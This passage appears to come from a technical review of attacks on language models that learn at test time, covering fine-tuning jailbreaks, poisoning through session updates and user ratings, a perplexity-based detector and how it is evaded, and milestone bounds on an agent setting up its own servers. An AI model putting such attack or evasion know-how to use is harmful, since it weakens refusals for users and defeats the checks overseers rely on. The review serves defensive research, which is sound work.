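The rise from 4% to 17% in the prompt-only setting is probably a little too high, because picking the best of four noisy results favours those that were high by chance. With the same number of steps for every model, the average never exceeds 13%. The effect can also fade with more training, as on Qwen2.5 7B, where it fell from 38% to 4%. But the researchers tuned their training settings for the target attack, so a version tuned for the prompt alone might do better.

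The other two averages hardly depend on this choice and would be 95% and 89% with a fixed number of steps. The contrast is clearest for Llama 3 70B, where training on the prompt alone raised the rate from 4% to 8%, a difference of two requests, while the other two attacks reached 94% and 92%. Larger size seems to protect a model from incidental damage but not from training meant to make it harmful.

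To test whether the examples worked simply because the model read them, as in many-shot jailbreaking, the researchers put the same five examples into the conversation without changing the weights. ASR@10 averaged 11%, and five of the seven models refused every time. With training, the average was 95%, so the weight change accounts for nearly all of the effect. In most set-ups, training on a single example was enough to seriously weaken refusals. Training on examples from one category of harm also weakened refusals in the others, with ASR@10 above 85% for almost every pair of categories.

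Antonelli and colleagues also report that the training adds to existing prompt-based attacks. After one training step on Llama 3 8B, the combination succeeded on 72% of requests, compared with 68% for the prompt attack alone, so the gain is again two requests. With more steps, plain requests succeeded almost 100% of the time, so the prompt attack could add almost nothing.

On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the averages were 23%, 86% and 89%. All seven models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

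### A commercial fine-tuning service

No provider offered a dedicated test-time training service when the researchers ran their tests, so they used Tinker, a commercial service for fine-tuning open models remotely, with the same settings as on their own machines. On GPT-OSS 120B, ASR@10 reached 100% with a few examples and 98% with a target. Training on the prompt alone had no effect. The researchers estimated that each attack cost less than two dollars.

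More training didn't always help the attacker. On Qwen3 8B, doubling the number of training steps cut the few-example attack's success rate from 56% to 2%.

The test is more informative about fine-tuning services in general than about test-time training, because a customer who can change the weights can do so for any purpose. Researchers had shown in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can remove safety training. The new finding is that a small amount is enough, at least on these models.

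### Broken replies that look like successes

Training on so little data can damage a model. Some adapted models kept repeating the opening of their reply, wrote gibberish, or returned a template with the blanks unfilled. Such replies are useless to a criminal, but a judge may count them as harmful because they often begin by agreeing to the request.

The researchers added 50 of these replies to a benchmark of 300 human-labelled replies. Their judge, Llama 3 70B, classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They describe this as overestimating ASR by up to 13 percentage points, but the 13 points are the drop in the judge's accuracy, which depends on how many broken replies they added. If they had added 100 and the judge had misclassified them all, its accuracy would have been 68% (273 of 400), a drop of 23 points. In a real test, ASR could be inflated by more or less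 than 13 points, depending on how often the adapted model breaks.

Their correction is a second check that tests only whether a reply is a real answer. Simple rules caught 45 of the 50 broken replies. A language model caught all 50, but it also rejected genuine answers that the benchmark had cut short. After the researchers told it to ignore the cut-offs, overall accuracy reached 92.3%. The results above already include this correction, since they count a reply as a success only if it is both a real answer and harmful.

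Broken text may also explain an odd result on harmless requests. The researchers say that training consistently made the models refuse less often, and in one run Qwen3 8B's refusals fell from 12.8% to 0.1%. But in another, Llama 3 8B's refusals rose from 30% to 58%, although the same training made it comply with most harmful requests. It seems more likely that the refusal judge, which had no check for broken replies, counted some of them as refusals than that the model became more cautious only on harmless requests.

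### The perplexity-shift detector

Antonelli and colleagues propose that the provider check what each update has done before letting the model answer. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and an attack of this kind makes harmful replies less surprising. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant reply. For each pair i it computes

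D(i) = perplexity before training − perplexity after training

and then

d = mean of D / standard deviation of D

The provider flags the update if d, the average fall in perplexity divided by its standard deviation, is above a threshold set for each model, which is 0.77 for Qwen3 8B. If perplexity falls by 30 on average with a standard deviation of 25, d is 1.2 and the update is flagged. If the standard deviation is 60 instead, d is 0.5 and the update passes. The detector compares the model before and after the update and does not use the user's data.

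The researchers tested it on four models, against the few-example attack only. It caught every harmful update in the test set and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. There were only about 50 harmful updates per model, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. The harmless updates came from general instructions and maths problems, which are easy to distinguish from criminal content. Updates from a customer adapting a model to toxicology papers would be harder to classify.

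They doubt that the detector would withstand an attacker who adapts to it, since the method depends on keeping the 100 pairs secret. They expect that an attacker who guessed the pairs, or who limited the shift on a similar public set, could probably evade detection, but they didn't test this.

### Updates kept for a whole session

In all these tests the weights return to θ after each request, so ten requests are ten separate attempts, like ten sessions with a frozen chatbot. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from SEMA's) studies a chat service that resets the weights only when the session ends. After each reply, the service trains an adapter on the user's latest message and uses the updated model for the next reply. The attacker can only send chat messages.

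The experiment used 100 scripted conversations that escalate in the style of FITD. Each has 12 messages, and the service trains on the first 11 but never on the final harmful request. Each conversation was run with weight updates on and with them off. Across four small models, turning updates on raised ASR@10 by an average of 22 percentage points, including from 20% to 51% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 19% to 43% on Gemma 4 E4B.

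Most of the gain disappeared when the service answered the attack messages but trained on other text, whether that text was harmless and on the same topic, harmful and on another topic, or harmless and unrelated. This is evidence against the idea that any update erodes refusals, which is how Antonelli and colleagues interpret their prompt-only result. They describe that setting as free of harmful data, but the prompt the model trained on was a harmful request.

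Restoring the weights sooner might not undo the damage. On Qwen3 8B, ASR@10 was 67% without updates and 85% with them. When Feng and colleagues restored the original weights for the last message but kept the conversation from the updated session, it was still 80%, probably because the conversation contained more compliant replies written by the updated model. The effect doesn't appear in every measure. When the model gave only its single most likely reply, the same comparison was 60% against 59%. With the conversation deleted and the updated weights kept, ASR@10 was 35%, compared with 5% for the original weights.

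Feng and colleagues also ran the perplexity detector, with its published threshold, on Qwen3 8B. It flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, although 73 of them succeeded. Recalibrating the threshold didn't help. Checking after every message instead of once at the end flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of ordinary ones, which is no better than guessing.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. The session updates mostly made the model more likely to answer one particular request, so perplexity didn't fall consistently across the 100 reference pairs. The few-example attack weakens refusals in every category, which is probably why it is so easy to detect.

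A much simpler defence, running Qwen3Guard on each message separately, did better. It flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. Feng and colleagues don't report how often it would have stopped an ordinary conversation. Attacks with more innocent wording might get past such a filter, but they gained little from the updates. Switching updates on changed success rates for ActorBreaker's questions by at most 2.5 points in either direction.

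### When the model's own answers set the target

Some systems adapt by reinforcement learning instead. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains itself to give that answer more often. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran this on maths problems with five small Qwen and Llama models. The weights changed over the whole run and were not reset after each problem.

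Training on maths alone barely changed how often jailbreaks worked. When the researchers mixed in harmful prompts, training strengthened whatever the model already did, usually refusing. On one set of attacks, the success rate fell from 74% to zero against Qwen 0.5B but rose from 82% to 94% against Qwen 1.5B. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so the majority vote rewards them strongly, while harmful replies vary and split the vote.

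An attacker has less control here than when supplying a target, but the method isn't safe. Mixing in harmless instruction-following prompts raised the attack success rate on Llama 3B from 4% to 20%, probably because the model learned to comply more readily in general. Prompts that tied a harmful request to a maths problem raised it on Llama 3 8B from about 1% to 45%. A filter that rewarded only numerical answers stopped the effects of plain harmful prompts in the one case Khattar and colleagues show, but it didn't stop those of the combined prompts. Mixing in harmful prompts also reduced the models' gains in maths, and in the worst case Llama 3 8B's accuracy after training fell from 14% to zero.

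### Architectures with learned memory

All of these experiments adapt ordinary transformers with general-purpose training. Titans and the end-to-end design of Tandon and colleagues instead learn before release how to update themselves, and they update only a designated part of the network. Limiting the updates in this way might make them harder to attack, since the rest of the network keeps whatever safety training it had. But they might also be easier to attack, because they update themselves on everything they read, so a hostile web page could change the weights without the user asking for any training.

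No published study appears to have tested either possibility. Behrouz and colleagues list evaluations of Titans on language modelling, commonsense reasoning, recall from long texts, time series and DNA, but none on safety. Anyone running such a test would face the reproduction problems that *Titans Revisited* describes. They would also need a version trained to refuse harmful requests, because otherwise an attack would have no refusals to break.

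The closest evidence comes from *Safin-1* (2026), a family of models from Shanghai AI Laboratory. These models compress what they read into a running internal state, save copies of it at intervals, and look up the relevant copies later. User input doesn't change the weights, so this is learned memory without test-time training. The developers compared the models with Qwen3.5 models given the same further training. Across five jailbreak benchmarks, the average attack success rate was 6.7% for the smaller Safin-1 model and 7.3% for its Qwen3.5 counterpart. For the larger pair, it was 5.9% and 6.9%. These differences are small, and the larger Safin-1 model did worse than its counterpart on two of the five benchmarks.

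The developers then trained an extra, permanent memory state on safety examples and left the rest of the model unchanged. This lowered the averages to 3.8% and 2.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.6% to 9.0% on the smaller model and from 17.6% to 19.6% on the larger. The larger model also lost an average of 3.4 points on four tests of general ability. The result suggests that a stored state can carry safety behaviour. *Safin-1* doesn't test whether a state could carry harmful behaviour just as well, because its benchmarks consist of standard jailbreak prompts, none of which tries to corrupt the memory.

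## Online learning and weights that change across users

In most of the test-time training experiments, the weights returned to their released values after each request or at the end of the session. A provider could instead keep the updates and serve the updated weights to everyone. One person's messages could then change the replies other people get, and opening a new session would not remove the damage.

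A model like this is what engineers call a controlled system: it has a state, and each input moves the state. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this description to work out how an attacker could steer a learner. In their set-up, the world supplies a random data point z(t) at each step, and the attacker replaces it with a point a(t) of his own. The learner then updates its weights θ with a fixed rule f:

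θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), a(t))

At each step the attacker is penalised for how far the weights are from his target and for how much he altered the data point. He tries to minimise the total penalty over time, with later penalties counting slightly less. He knows the learning rule, the starting weights and all the data so far, but not future data. This is a Markov decision process, like the one DialTree uses, but its state is the weights and the incoming data point instead of a conversation.

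### A model with one weight

The one-weight model from the start of the report, in which each input pulls the weight part of the way towards it, shows what an attacker can reach. Let the update rule be

w(t+1) = (1 − η) w(t) + η z(t)

with η = 0.05, a starting weight of 0 and inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the model behaves harmfully whenever w is above 0.5. An attacker who sends every input will always send 1, because a larger input always gives a larger weight. After t inputs the weight is 1 − 0.95^t, which is 0.487 after 13 inputs and 0.512 after 14, so he needs 14.

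The reachable set is the set of all states that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce. Here, after t inputs, it is every weight from 0 to 1 − 0.95^t. Since the top of that range is 0.487 after 13 inputs, no attacker can cause harm within 13 inputs, even a skilled one who watches the model closely. An operator who resets the weight to 0 after every 13 inputs is safe indefinitely. Proving this worst-case guarantee requires finding only the worst sequence, not testing the infinitely many possible ones.

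Now suppose the attacker supplies only 30% of the inputs and the rest are 0. The average weight rises to 0.3 and no further, which sounds safe, but it depends on what "30%" means. If he supplies at most three of any ten consecutive inputs, the weight can never exceed

0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) × (1 + 0.95^10 + 0.95^20 + ...) = 0.355

and the guarantee holds forever. If each input instead has an independent 30% chance of being his, the weight will be above 0.5 about 0.5% of the time, because he will sometimes get several inputs close together. From a weight of 0.3, seven in a row are enough. And if he can use his share whenever he likes, he can send 30 of the first 100 inputs in a row and push the weight to 0.79. A limit on the attacker's overall share therefore guarantees very little unless it also applies over short periods.

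The guarantee also fails if inputs have no upper limit, since a single input of 11 takes the weight from 0 to 0.55. It fails too if the operator is wrong about the learning rule, because with η = 0.1 the attacker needs only seven inputs. An operator will usually know the learning rate, but not how an update changes a language model's behaviour. The model has billions of weights, nobody knows which combinations of them are harmful, and a larger input doesn't always push the model in the same direction.

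### Planning several steps ahead

The best attack is obvious in the one-weight model. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of searching for the best attack on learners where it is harder to identify.

At every step, the first method draws a possible future from the data seen so far, works out the best series of changes for up to 100 steps ahead, and makes only the first change. It then plans again from the new weights. The second method uses reinforcement learning to train an attack policy once, before the attack starts, and applies it at every step without retraining. It doesn't need a formula for the learning rule, so in principle it also works against a learner whose rule the attacker doesn't know.

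In a simple test, the data formed two clusters centred on −1 and +1. The learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker tried to push them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 if he did nothing and 1,256 if he knew all the future data. The planner reached 1,265 and the trained policy 1,267, so both achieved more than 99% of the possible improvement. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the current step's loss, reached 3,372, achieving about 11% of that improvement.

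Greedy attacks fail here because the learner moves only 1% of the way at each step, so even a large change to one data point hardly shifts the weights and never seems worth the penalty. The planner accepts the penalty for large changes early, then needs only small ones to hold the estimates in place. A tester who looks only one step ahead could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker who plans further ahead can do to a model that keeps learning.

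The same pattern appeared on ten real datasets, where the learners were simple classifiers and clustering algorithms. With 80 steps of look-ahead, the planner matched the attacker who knew the future on all seven datasets where that much computation was practical. On the other three, the planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and the trained policy did better than the planner. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) had also found that attacks designed for sequential data did significantly better than attacks that ignored the order, but its attacker knew the whole stream in advance.

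Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution. The bound shrinks as the attacker's estimate of the distribution improves. But with their discount factor of 0.99, it is below the largest possible loss only if the estimate's error is less than about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. Their experiments are better evidence that the attacker's ignorance of future data hardly protects the learner.

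These tests differ quite a bit from an attack on a language model. The largest learner had 60 parameters, and the attacker could see them all and replace every data point.

### Certificates for learners under attack

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, looked for guarantees against an attacker who watches the learner and adapts. At each step, the learner receives the attacker's data point with a fixed probability and an ordinary one otherwise. The attacker can use any strategy, but the point must lie within set limits. The guarantee is an upper bound on the learner's long-run average loss, where the loss measures whatever harm the attacker wants to cause.

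To calculate it, they pick any function λ of the weights. The long-run average loss can't exceed the largest value, over all possible weights and all allowed attacker inputs, of

(expected λ of the next weights) + ℓ(current weights) − λ(current weights)

This works because the next weights at one step are the current weights at the following step. Over a long run, the average of λ is the same for both, so the two λ terms cancel and leave the average loss, which can't be higher than the maximum.

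For example, suppose that in the one-weight model the attacker controls each input with probability 0.3, the other inputs are 0, and the loss is w. With λ = 0, the bound is 1, the largest possible weight, which is true but useless. With λ = 10w, the expression becomes 0.5w + 0.15z, which is at most 0.65. With λ = 20w, the w terms cancel and leave 0.3z, so the bound is 0.3, exactly the average that an attacker can achieve. Every choice of λ gives a valid bound, but it is difficult to find one that gives a useful bound.

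Bose and colleagues did this for two kinds of learner. The first estimates an average and follows the same rule as the one-weight model, but in 20 dimensions and with random noise added as a defence. The second is a linear classifier that takes a small training step on each example, with a penalty that keeps its weights small. They restricted λ to quadratic functions for both learners so that a standard optimisation program could find the best one.

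They tested the classifier on pairs of image categories, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with the attacker controlling 1–5% of the data. The loss under their attacks always stayed below the certified bound. This bound is proven, unlike those that Liu and colleagues estimated from samples, so the attacks mainly show how loose it might be. Some settings of the learning rate and the penalty made the classifier much easier to attack, and the certificate can help a developer avoid them.

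The results for the noise defence are harder to accept. Bose and colleagues report that carefully shaped noise did much better than no defence, but in their published formula noise can only raise the certified loss, because an attacker can play exactly as he would without the noise, which then adds to the error. The formula also seems to have a sign error, since no quadratic function can meet its conditions as printed.

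The experiment closest to a language model used HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot replies. Bose and colleagues trained a reward model, which developers use to train chatbots, to predict how highly people would rate a reply. An existing language model (BERT), which they kept fixed, turned each reply into numbers, and they trained only a linear layer on top. The certificate therefore covers a very small part of the system, and they leave deep networks to future work. The bound also covers only the long-run average, which in the one-weight model stays at 0.3 although the weight sometimes goes above 0.5. The theorem allows other losses, such as one that is 1 whenever the model is harmful and 0 otherwise, but a useful bound on that loss would be harder to compute.

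### One user's ratings

Chatbot users normally can't choose what goes into the training data, but many services let them rate replies, and providers sometimes train on the ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could plant false claims in a shared model by rating its replies. Niu and colleagues would not class this as test-time learning, because the feedback reaches the model only through a later, separate training run, but the effect on other users is the same.

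The attacker writes prompts and gives thumbs up or down, but the model has to produce the false claim itself. Upvotes can reinforce the claim only if the model produces it sometimes but not always. The attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials, so this prompt also works on a much stronger model than the ones Hillel and colleagues trained.

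The study simulated the provider's side. The main experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attacker. After training, the model was tested on the planted claims without the attacker's prompt. In multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, it chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider who checked only a standard benchmark before release would probably not notice the change.

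The attack was weaker on open questions. When asked to write code, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its answers. But for the invented animals and the fake news, it went back to its original answers in all the standard tests, even when as many as 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack seems much better at making a model favour something it already does than at teaching it something new.

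Adding honest ratings didn't help much. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that most honest ratings are about other things, so they don't push against the false claim. This is a serious problem for any guarantee based on the attacker's share of the data. In the one-weight model, the other inputs were 0 and kept pulling the weight back. If the other inputs leave the weight unchanged, 14 attacker inputs are enough, even with a million others in between.

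The study has clear limits. When the researchers switched from KTO, a training method that uses single ratings, to DPO, which uses pairs of replies, the effect on multiple-choice questions was 11%. They call this comparable, but it is far below 65%. They didn't test any filter, and 200 similar ratings from one account would be easy to spot. They also trained the model only once, so the attacker didn't adapt. A more determined attacker would check each new release and adjust the next ratings, and the planning methods of Zhang and colleagues would matter in that case.

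### Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within a day after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. Users found that Tay would repeat text on request, and many of the worst posts were copies of what someone had just typed. A chatbot whose weights are frozen can also repeat text, so at least some of Tay's behaviour did not require learning from users, although people often cite it as an example of that.

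Other offensive posts were replies to ordinary questions, and these might have come from online learning or from the original training data. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but it never published enough detail to show which explanation was right. Researchers could have tested this by asking the same neutral questions from a new account before and after the attack and comparing the answers.

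### Undoing the damage

In the one-weight model, an operator with a log can undo an attack exactly. An input of 1 at the fifth step adds 0.05 × 0.95^9, or about 0.03, to the weight after 14 steps, and the operator can subtract that amount. This works because the weight is a sum of separate contributions from each input. A neural network's weights can't be separated this way, so removing one bad example means returning to a copy saved before it arrived and training again on everything else. Restoring the copy without retraining takes less computation, but it also discards what the model learned from honest users since then.

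Persistent memory is easier to repair than weights, because an operator can read an entry and delete it, along with any copies. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, compared updating memory with updating weights. MEMBRANE is a filter that decides whether to block a request. It stores short notes on each type of attack, paired with similar requests that it should allow. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same filter model on the interactions they had used to write the notes. They then tested both versions on a type of attack they had left out, and repeated this for six attacks.

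| Filter | Attacks let through | Harmless requests refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, then fixed | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9 |
| Memory, fixed | 23.5% | 3.4% | 84.8 |
| Memory, still learning during the test | 12.7% | 4.5% | 90.9 |

Choi and colleagues emphasise that the memory did better than fine-tuning, but in that comparison only the memory could learn from the new attack as it arrived. When both were held fixed, fine-tuning scored higher.

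The side effects matter more for reversibility. On XSTest, a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the original model refused 16%, the version with memory 9%, and the fine-tuned versions 52.5% on average. A small amount of training on attacks had changed the model's behaviour on unrelated requests, while a note affects only the requests that retrieve it.

Choi and colleagues base their claim that memory is easier to repair than model weights on how memory works, but they didn't test it by planting a harmful update and trying to remove it. Someone still has to notice that an entry is false. Choi and colleagues found that giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal retrieval weight stopped planted ones from being retrieved, which limits the damage before anyone has found them. Model weights have no obvious equivalent, because once training has mixed an untrusted user's ratings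 into the model, the provider has no separate entry to downweight.

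## How saved progress changes the evidence needed for a safety bound

An attacker can build on earlier progress, such as a planted note or altered weights, until someone deletes the note or restores the old weights. A tester who ignores this will overestimate how much a clean test result rules out. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate the size of this error for a related problem, in which an AI agent keeps trying to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers.

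Agents rarely finish such tasks, and testers learn little from a failed full run because the agent may never have reached the difficult part. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing earlier results, but it had mostly failed to obtain them. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed the milestone method in 2024 to address this problem. Testers divide the task into ordered steps, or milestones, and run the agent a few times from a prepared state at each one. If every run fails, the result is called a "clean sheet".

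### A chain of milestones

In the model, the agent must pass k milestones in order. It attempts one milestone at a time, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A campaign has up to B attempts. Under full reset, a failure sends the agent back to the start. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and only has to retry the current one.

Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. The run can begin at any of the first B − k + 1 attempts, and each possible run has probability p^k, so

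P(completion) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p^k ≈ B·p^k

Under full retention, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are B(B − 1)...(B − k + 1)/k! ways to choose their positions, so

P(completion) ≤ [B(B − 1)...(B − k + 1)/k!] × p^k ≈ (B·p)^k / k!

The approximations are accurate when p is small and B is large, as long as B·p^k is small under full reset and B·p is small under full retention. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under full reset and multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

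Checkpoints fall between full reset and full retention. They divide the chain into *a* segments, and a failure sends the agent back to the start of the current segment. The risk is about B^a·p^k / a!, as long as the agent is unlikely to complete any given segment. Full reset corresponds to *a* = 1 and full retention to *a* = k.

Suppose a task has four milestones, p is 1%, and the agent gets 1,000 attempts. The exact chances are very different:

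| After a failure, the agent returns to | Chance of completion |
|---|---|
| The start | 0.001% |
| A checkpoint after the third milestone, if it has reached it | 0.09% |
| A checkpoint after the second milestone, if it has reached it | 0.5% |
| The milestone it just failed | 99% |

A checkpoint after the third milestone helps the agent less than one in the middle, because the agent still has to pass three milestones in a row. The fourth milestone then takes only about 100 attempts on average, so it offers little protection. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for large budgets and rare successes, the most efficient test plan divides its tests equally among the milestones in the segments that the agent is unlikely to complete, and uses almost none on the others.

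### What forty failures can rule out

The paper's worked example uses results from Phuong and colleagues, who tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues bounded the chance that one complete run succeeds at less than one in 2,700, but made no claim about repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

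The first step is to find the success rates that the record leaves open. If each milestone has success rate p, forty failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^40. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.088

With any higher rate, a record of only failures would occur less than one time in 40. One milestone could have a higher rate if the others had lower ones. Ten failures at one milestone, taken alone, are consistent with a rate of up to 31%, but the other three milestones would then need rates of zero to fit the whole record, and the agent could never finish. The risk of completion is highest when the four rates are equal under full retention, and when they are very nearly equal under full reset.

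Four successes in a row then have probability 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. Under full reset, (B − 3) × 0.00006 must be at most 0.01, which allows 169 attempts. This bound is slightly pessimistic, because a run that fails partway still uses up several attempts. For a tighter result, the researchers had a computer divide the possible combinations of rates into about 1.3 million small regions and bound the risk in each. This raised the limit to 185 attempts. At 186 attempts, equal rates of 8.8% put the risk just above 1%.

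Under full retention, the same forty failures limit the risk to 1% for only 10 attempts. The risk is 0.8% at 10 attempts and slightly above 1% at 11. An agent with a success rate of 8.8% that kept its progress would finish within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. So the forty failures that limit the risk to 1% under full reset are also compatible with near-certain completion under full retention.

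More testing helps much less when the agent keeps its progress:

| Failed tests at each of four milestones | Attempts allowed, full reset | Attempts allowed, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

The full-reset column uses the simpler bound. Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest rate consistent with the record. This divides p^4 by about 16, so the safe number of attempts under full reset rises about 16-fold. Under full retention the risk depends on B·p, so the safe number of attempts only about doubles.

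Testing for a large campaign can become impractical. Ruling out a rate p at 97.5% confidence takes about 3.7/p failures in total. For a million attempts and a target of one in 10,000, the paper's test plans need about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

### The transport assumption

These limits apply to a deployed agent only if its chance of success at each milestone is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened so far, including what it remembers, the tools it has set up and the help it has received. The paper calls this the transport assumption, and tests that start from prepared states don't check it. Similarly, the p^k bound of Liu and colleagues for a k-turn conversation needs a limit on per-turn risk that holds in every safe state.

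It isn't enough for the limit to hold on average. In the paper's counterexample, each campaign has two milestones and two attempts, and all progress is kept between attempts. At the start of each campaign, a hidden variable is set to 1 with probability r and to 0 otherwise. Every attempt in the campaign succeeds if the variable is 1 and fails if it is 0.

Suppose r is 10%. A tester who starts a new campaign for every test measures a 10% success rate at each milestone, multiplies the two rates and estimates that the agent completes the task 1% of the time. The agent actually completes it 10% of the time, because once it has passed the first milestone it is certain to pass the second.

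The same thing can happen with the forty failures. If a hidden variable equals 1 in 8.8% of campaigns, forty tests from fresh campaigns are as likely as before to all fail. The agent then completes the task in its first four attempts 8.8% of the time, well above the 1% target. The reset rule makes no difference because the agent never fails in those campaigns. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a related result on software reliability by Bishop and Povyakalo. If attempts can depend on each other in any way, forty tests of separate milestones provide no more evidence than forty tests of the complete task. The advantage of testing milestones separately therefore depends on the transport assumption.

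*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how well results from prepared states carry over to complete tasks. It compared the milestone method's estimates, based on 100 runs per milestone, with 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks that involved logic, maths and running code. When only the final answer counted, the method underestimated the success rate, and the true rate was outside its 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks. When a run also had to pass every milestone in order, the true rate was outside the interval for only one task. Agents had found routes to the answer that didn't follow the testers' milestones, which the chain model assumes can't happen. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so the figures are old, but newer agents will probably find more alternative routes.

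Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten current coding agents on harmless work, using chains of 20 requests in which each agent had to build on the code it had left behind. When the agents took requests one at a time from prepared states, they completed 95% of them. At that rate, 20 independent requests would all succeed 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking earlier work, so in this case the results from prepared states predicted the average quite well.

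The chance of success did depend on history, though, since requests on broken code failed about twice as often as requests on clean code. This doesn't invalidate a safety bound, which only needs an upper limit on success. Differences between chains matter more. With a 51% chance of finishing a chain, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.7% of the time, but the agents finished only 71% of chains at least once. (The 51% is higher than the 39% because it includes chains in which the agent later fixed its mistakes.) Some chains were hard for every agent, so an agent that has passed ten requests is probably on an easier chain and has a better-than-average chance at the next one. A tester who averages over different tasks can miss this, as in the hidden-variable example.

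### When failed attempts help

The paper lists agents that improve across attempts as one case where the transport assumption can fail. Suppose an agent must pass one milestone, and its success rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. It has a 90% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 18% if the rate stays at 1%. A tester who restores the original state before each test will measure only the initial 1% rate.

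If a model trains on its users' messages, an attacker may make progress even when the model refuses, because the refused message may still have changed the weights. The chain model doesn't cover this case, even with full retention, because in it a failure never improves the agent's position.

In their session experiments, Feng, Qu and colleagues found that the updated weights made Qwen3 8B more likely to comply, even after deleting the conversation. Finding no failures in tests of the original weights gives little evidence about how the model behaves after such a session.

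### From dangerous tasks to attacks on a model

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't discuss red-teaming, so applying their model to an attack on a chatbot goes beyond their paper. In such an attack, the milestones would be the steps that lead to a harmful reply, and the attempts would be the attacker's messages or sessions.

An attacker who has to open a new conversation after every refusal faces full reset. If he can edit the refused message and try again, as Crescendomation does, he keeps his progress. A frozen model can therefore allow full retention within a session, even though no progress carries over to the next one.

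With persistent memory, progress can also survive between sessions, because a stored note acts as a checkpoint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false records meant to change what it does, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who sent ten documents would have a 49% chance of getting at least one record stored. The assistant could then retrieve that record and act on it in any later related session.

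An operator can limit the effect of saved progress by clearing the state regularly. Take the four-milestone chain with full retention and a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, and suppose the operator returns everything to the start after every tenth attempt. The attacker then has a 0.8% chance of completing the chain in each block of ten attempts, and about a 13% chance over 170 attempts. Success would be almost certain without clearing, but 13% is still much higher than the 1% that a reset after every failure would give.

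The success rates are harder to carry over, because they depend on the attacker as well as the model. DialTree succeeded far more often than X-Teaming against the same models, so forty failures by a weak attacker don't bound a strong attacker's success rate. An attacker who learns from refusals also gets better during a campaign, so the transport assumption can fail even if the model never changes. Attackers may also bypass the tester's milestones, for example by getting a harmful reply without storing anything in memory.

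It is also unclear whose attempts should count towards B. If each user has a separate memory, one user's progress doesn't help other attackers. If a provider trains one set of weights on everyone's messages, all the attempts can add to the same progress. Under full retention, the forty failures would support only ten attempts in total, which ten attackers could use up with one message each.

A common way to scale test results to deployment is to multiply the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this, and describes the result as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions and doesn't model correlated, adaptive or adversarial behaviour. The estimate may be reasonable for ordinary use of a frozen chatbot, but the failure rate of a model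 that keeps state can change as people use it.

A tester could make the transport assumption more plausible by also testing from states an attacker might create, such as a memory containing planted notes or weights updated on failed attacks. The highest success rate across these states would be a better basis for the bound than the rate from a clean start. It would still not guarantee the bound, because the assumption covers every possible history and a tester can try only some of them.
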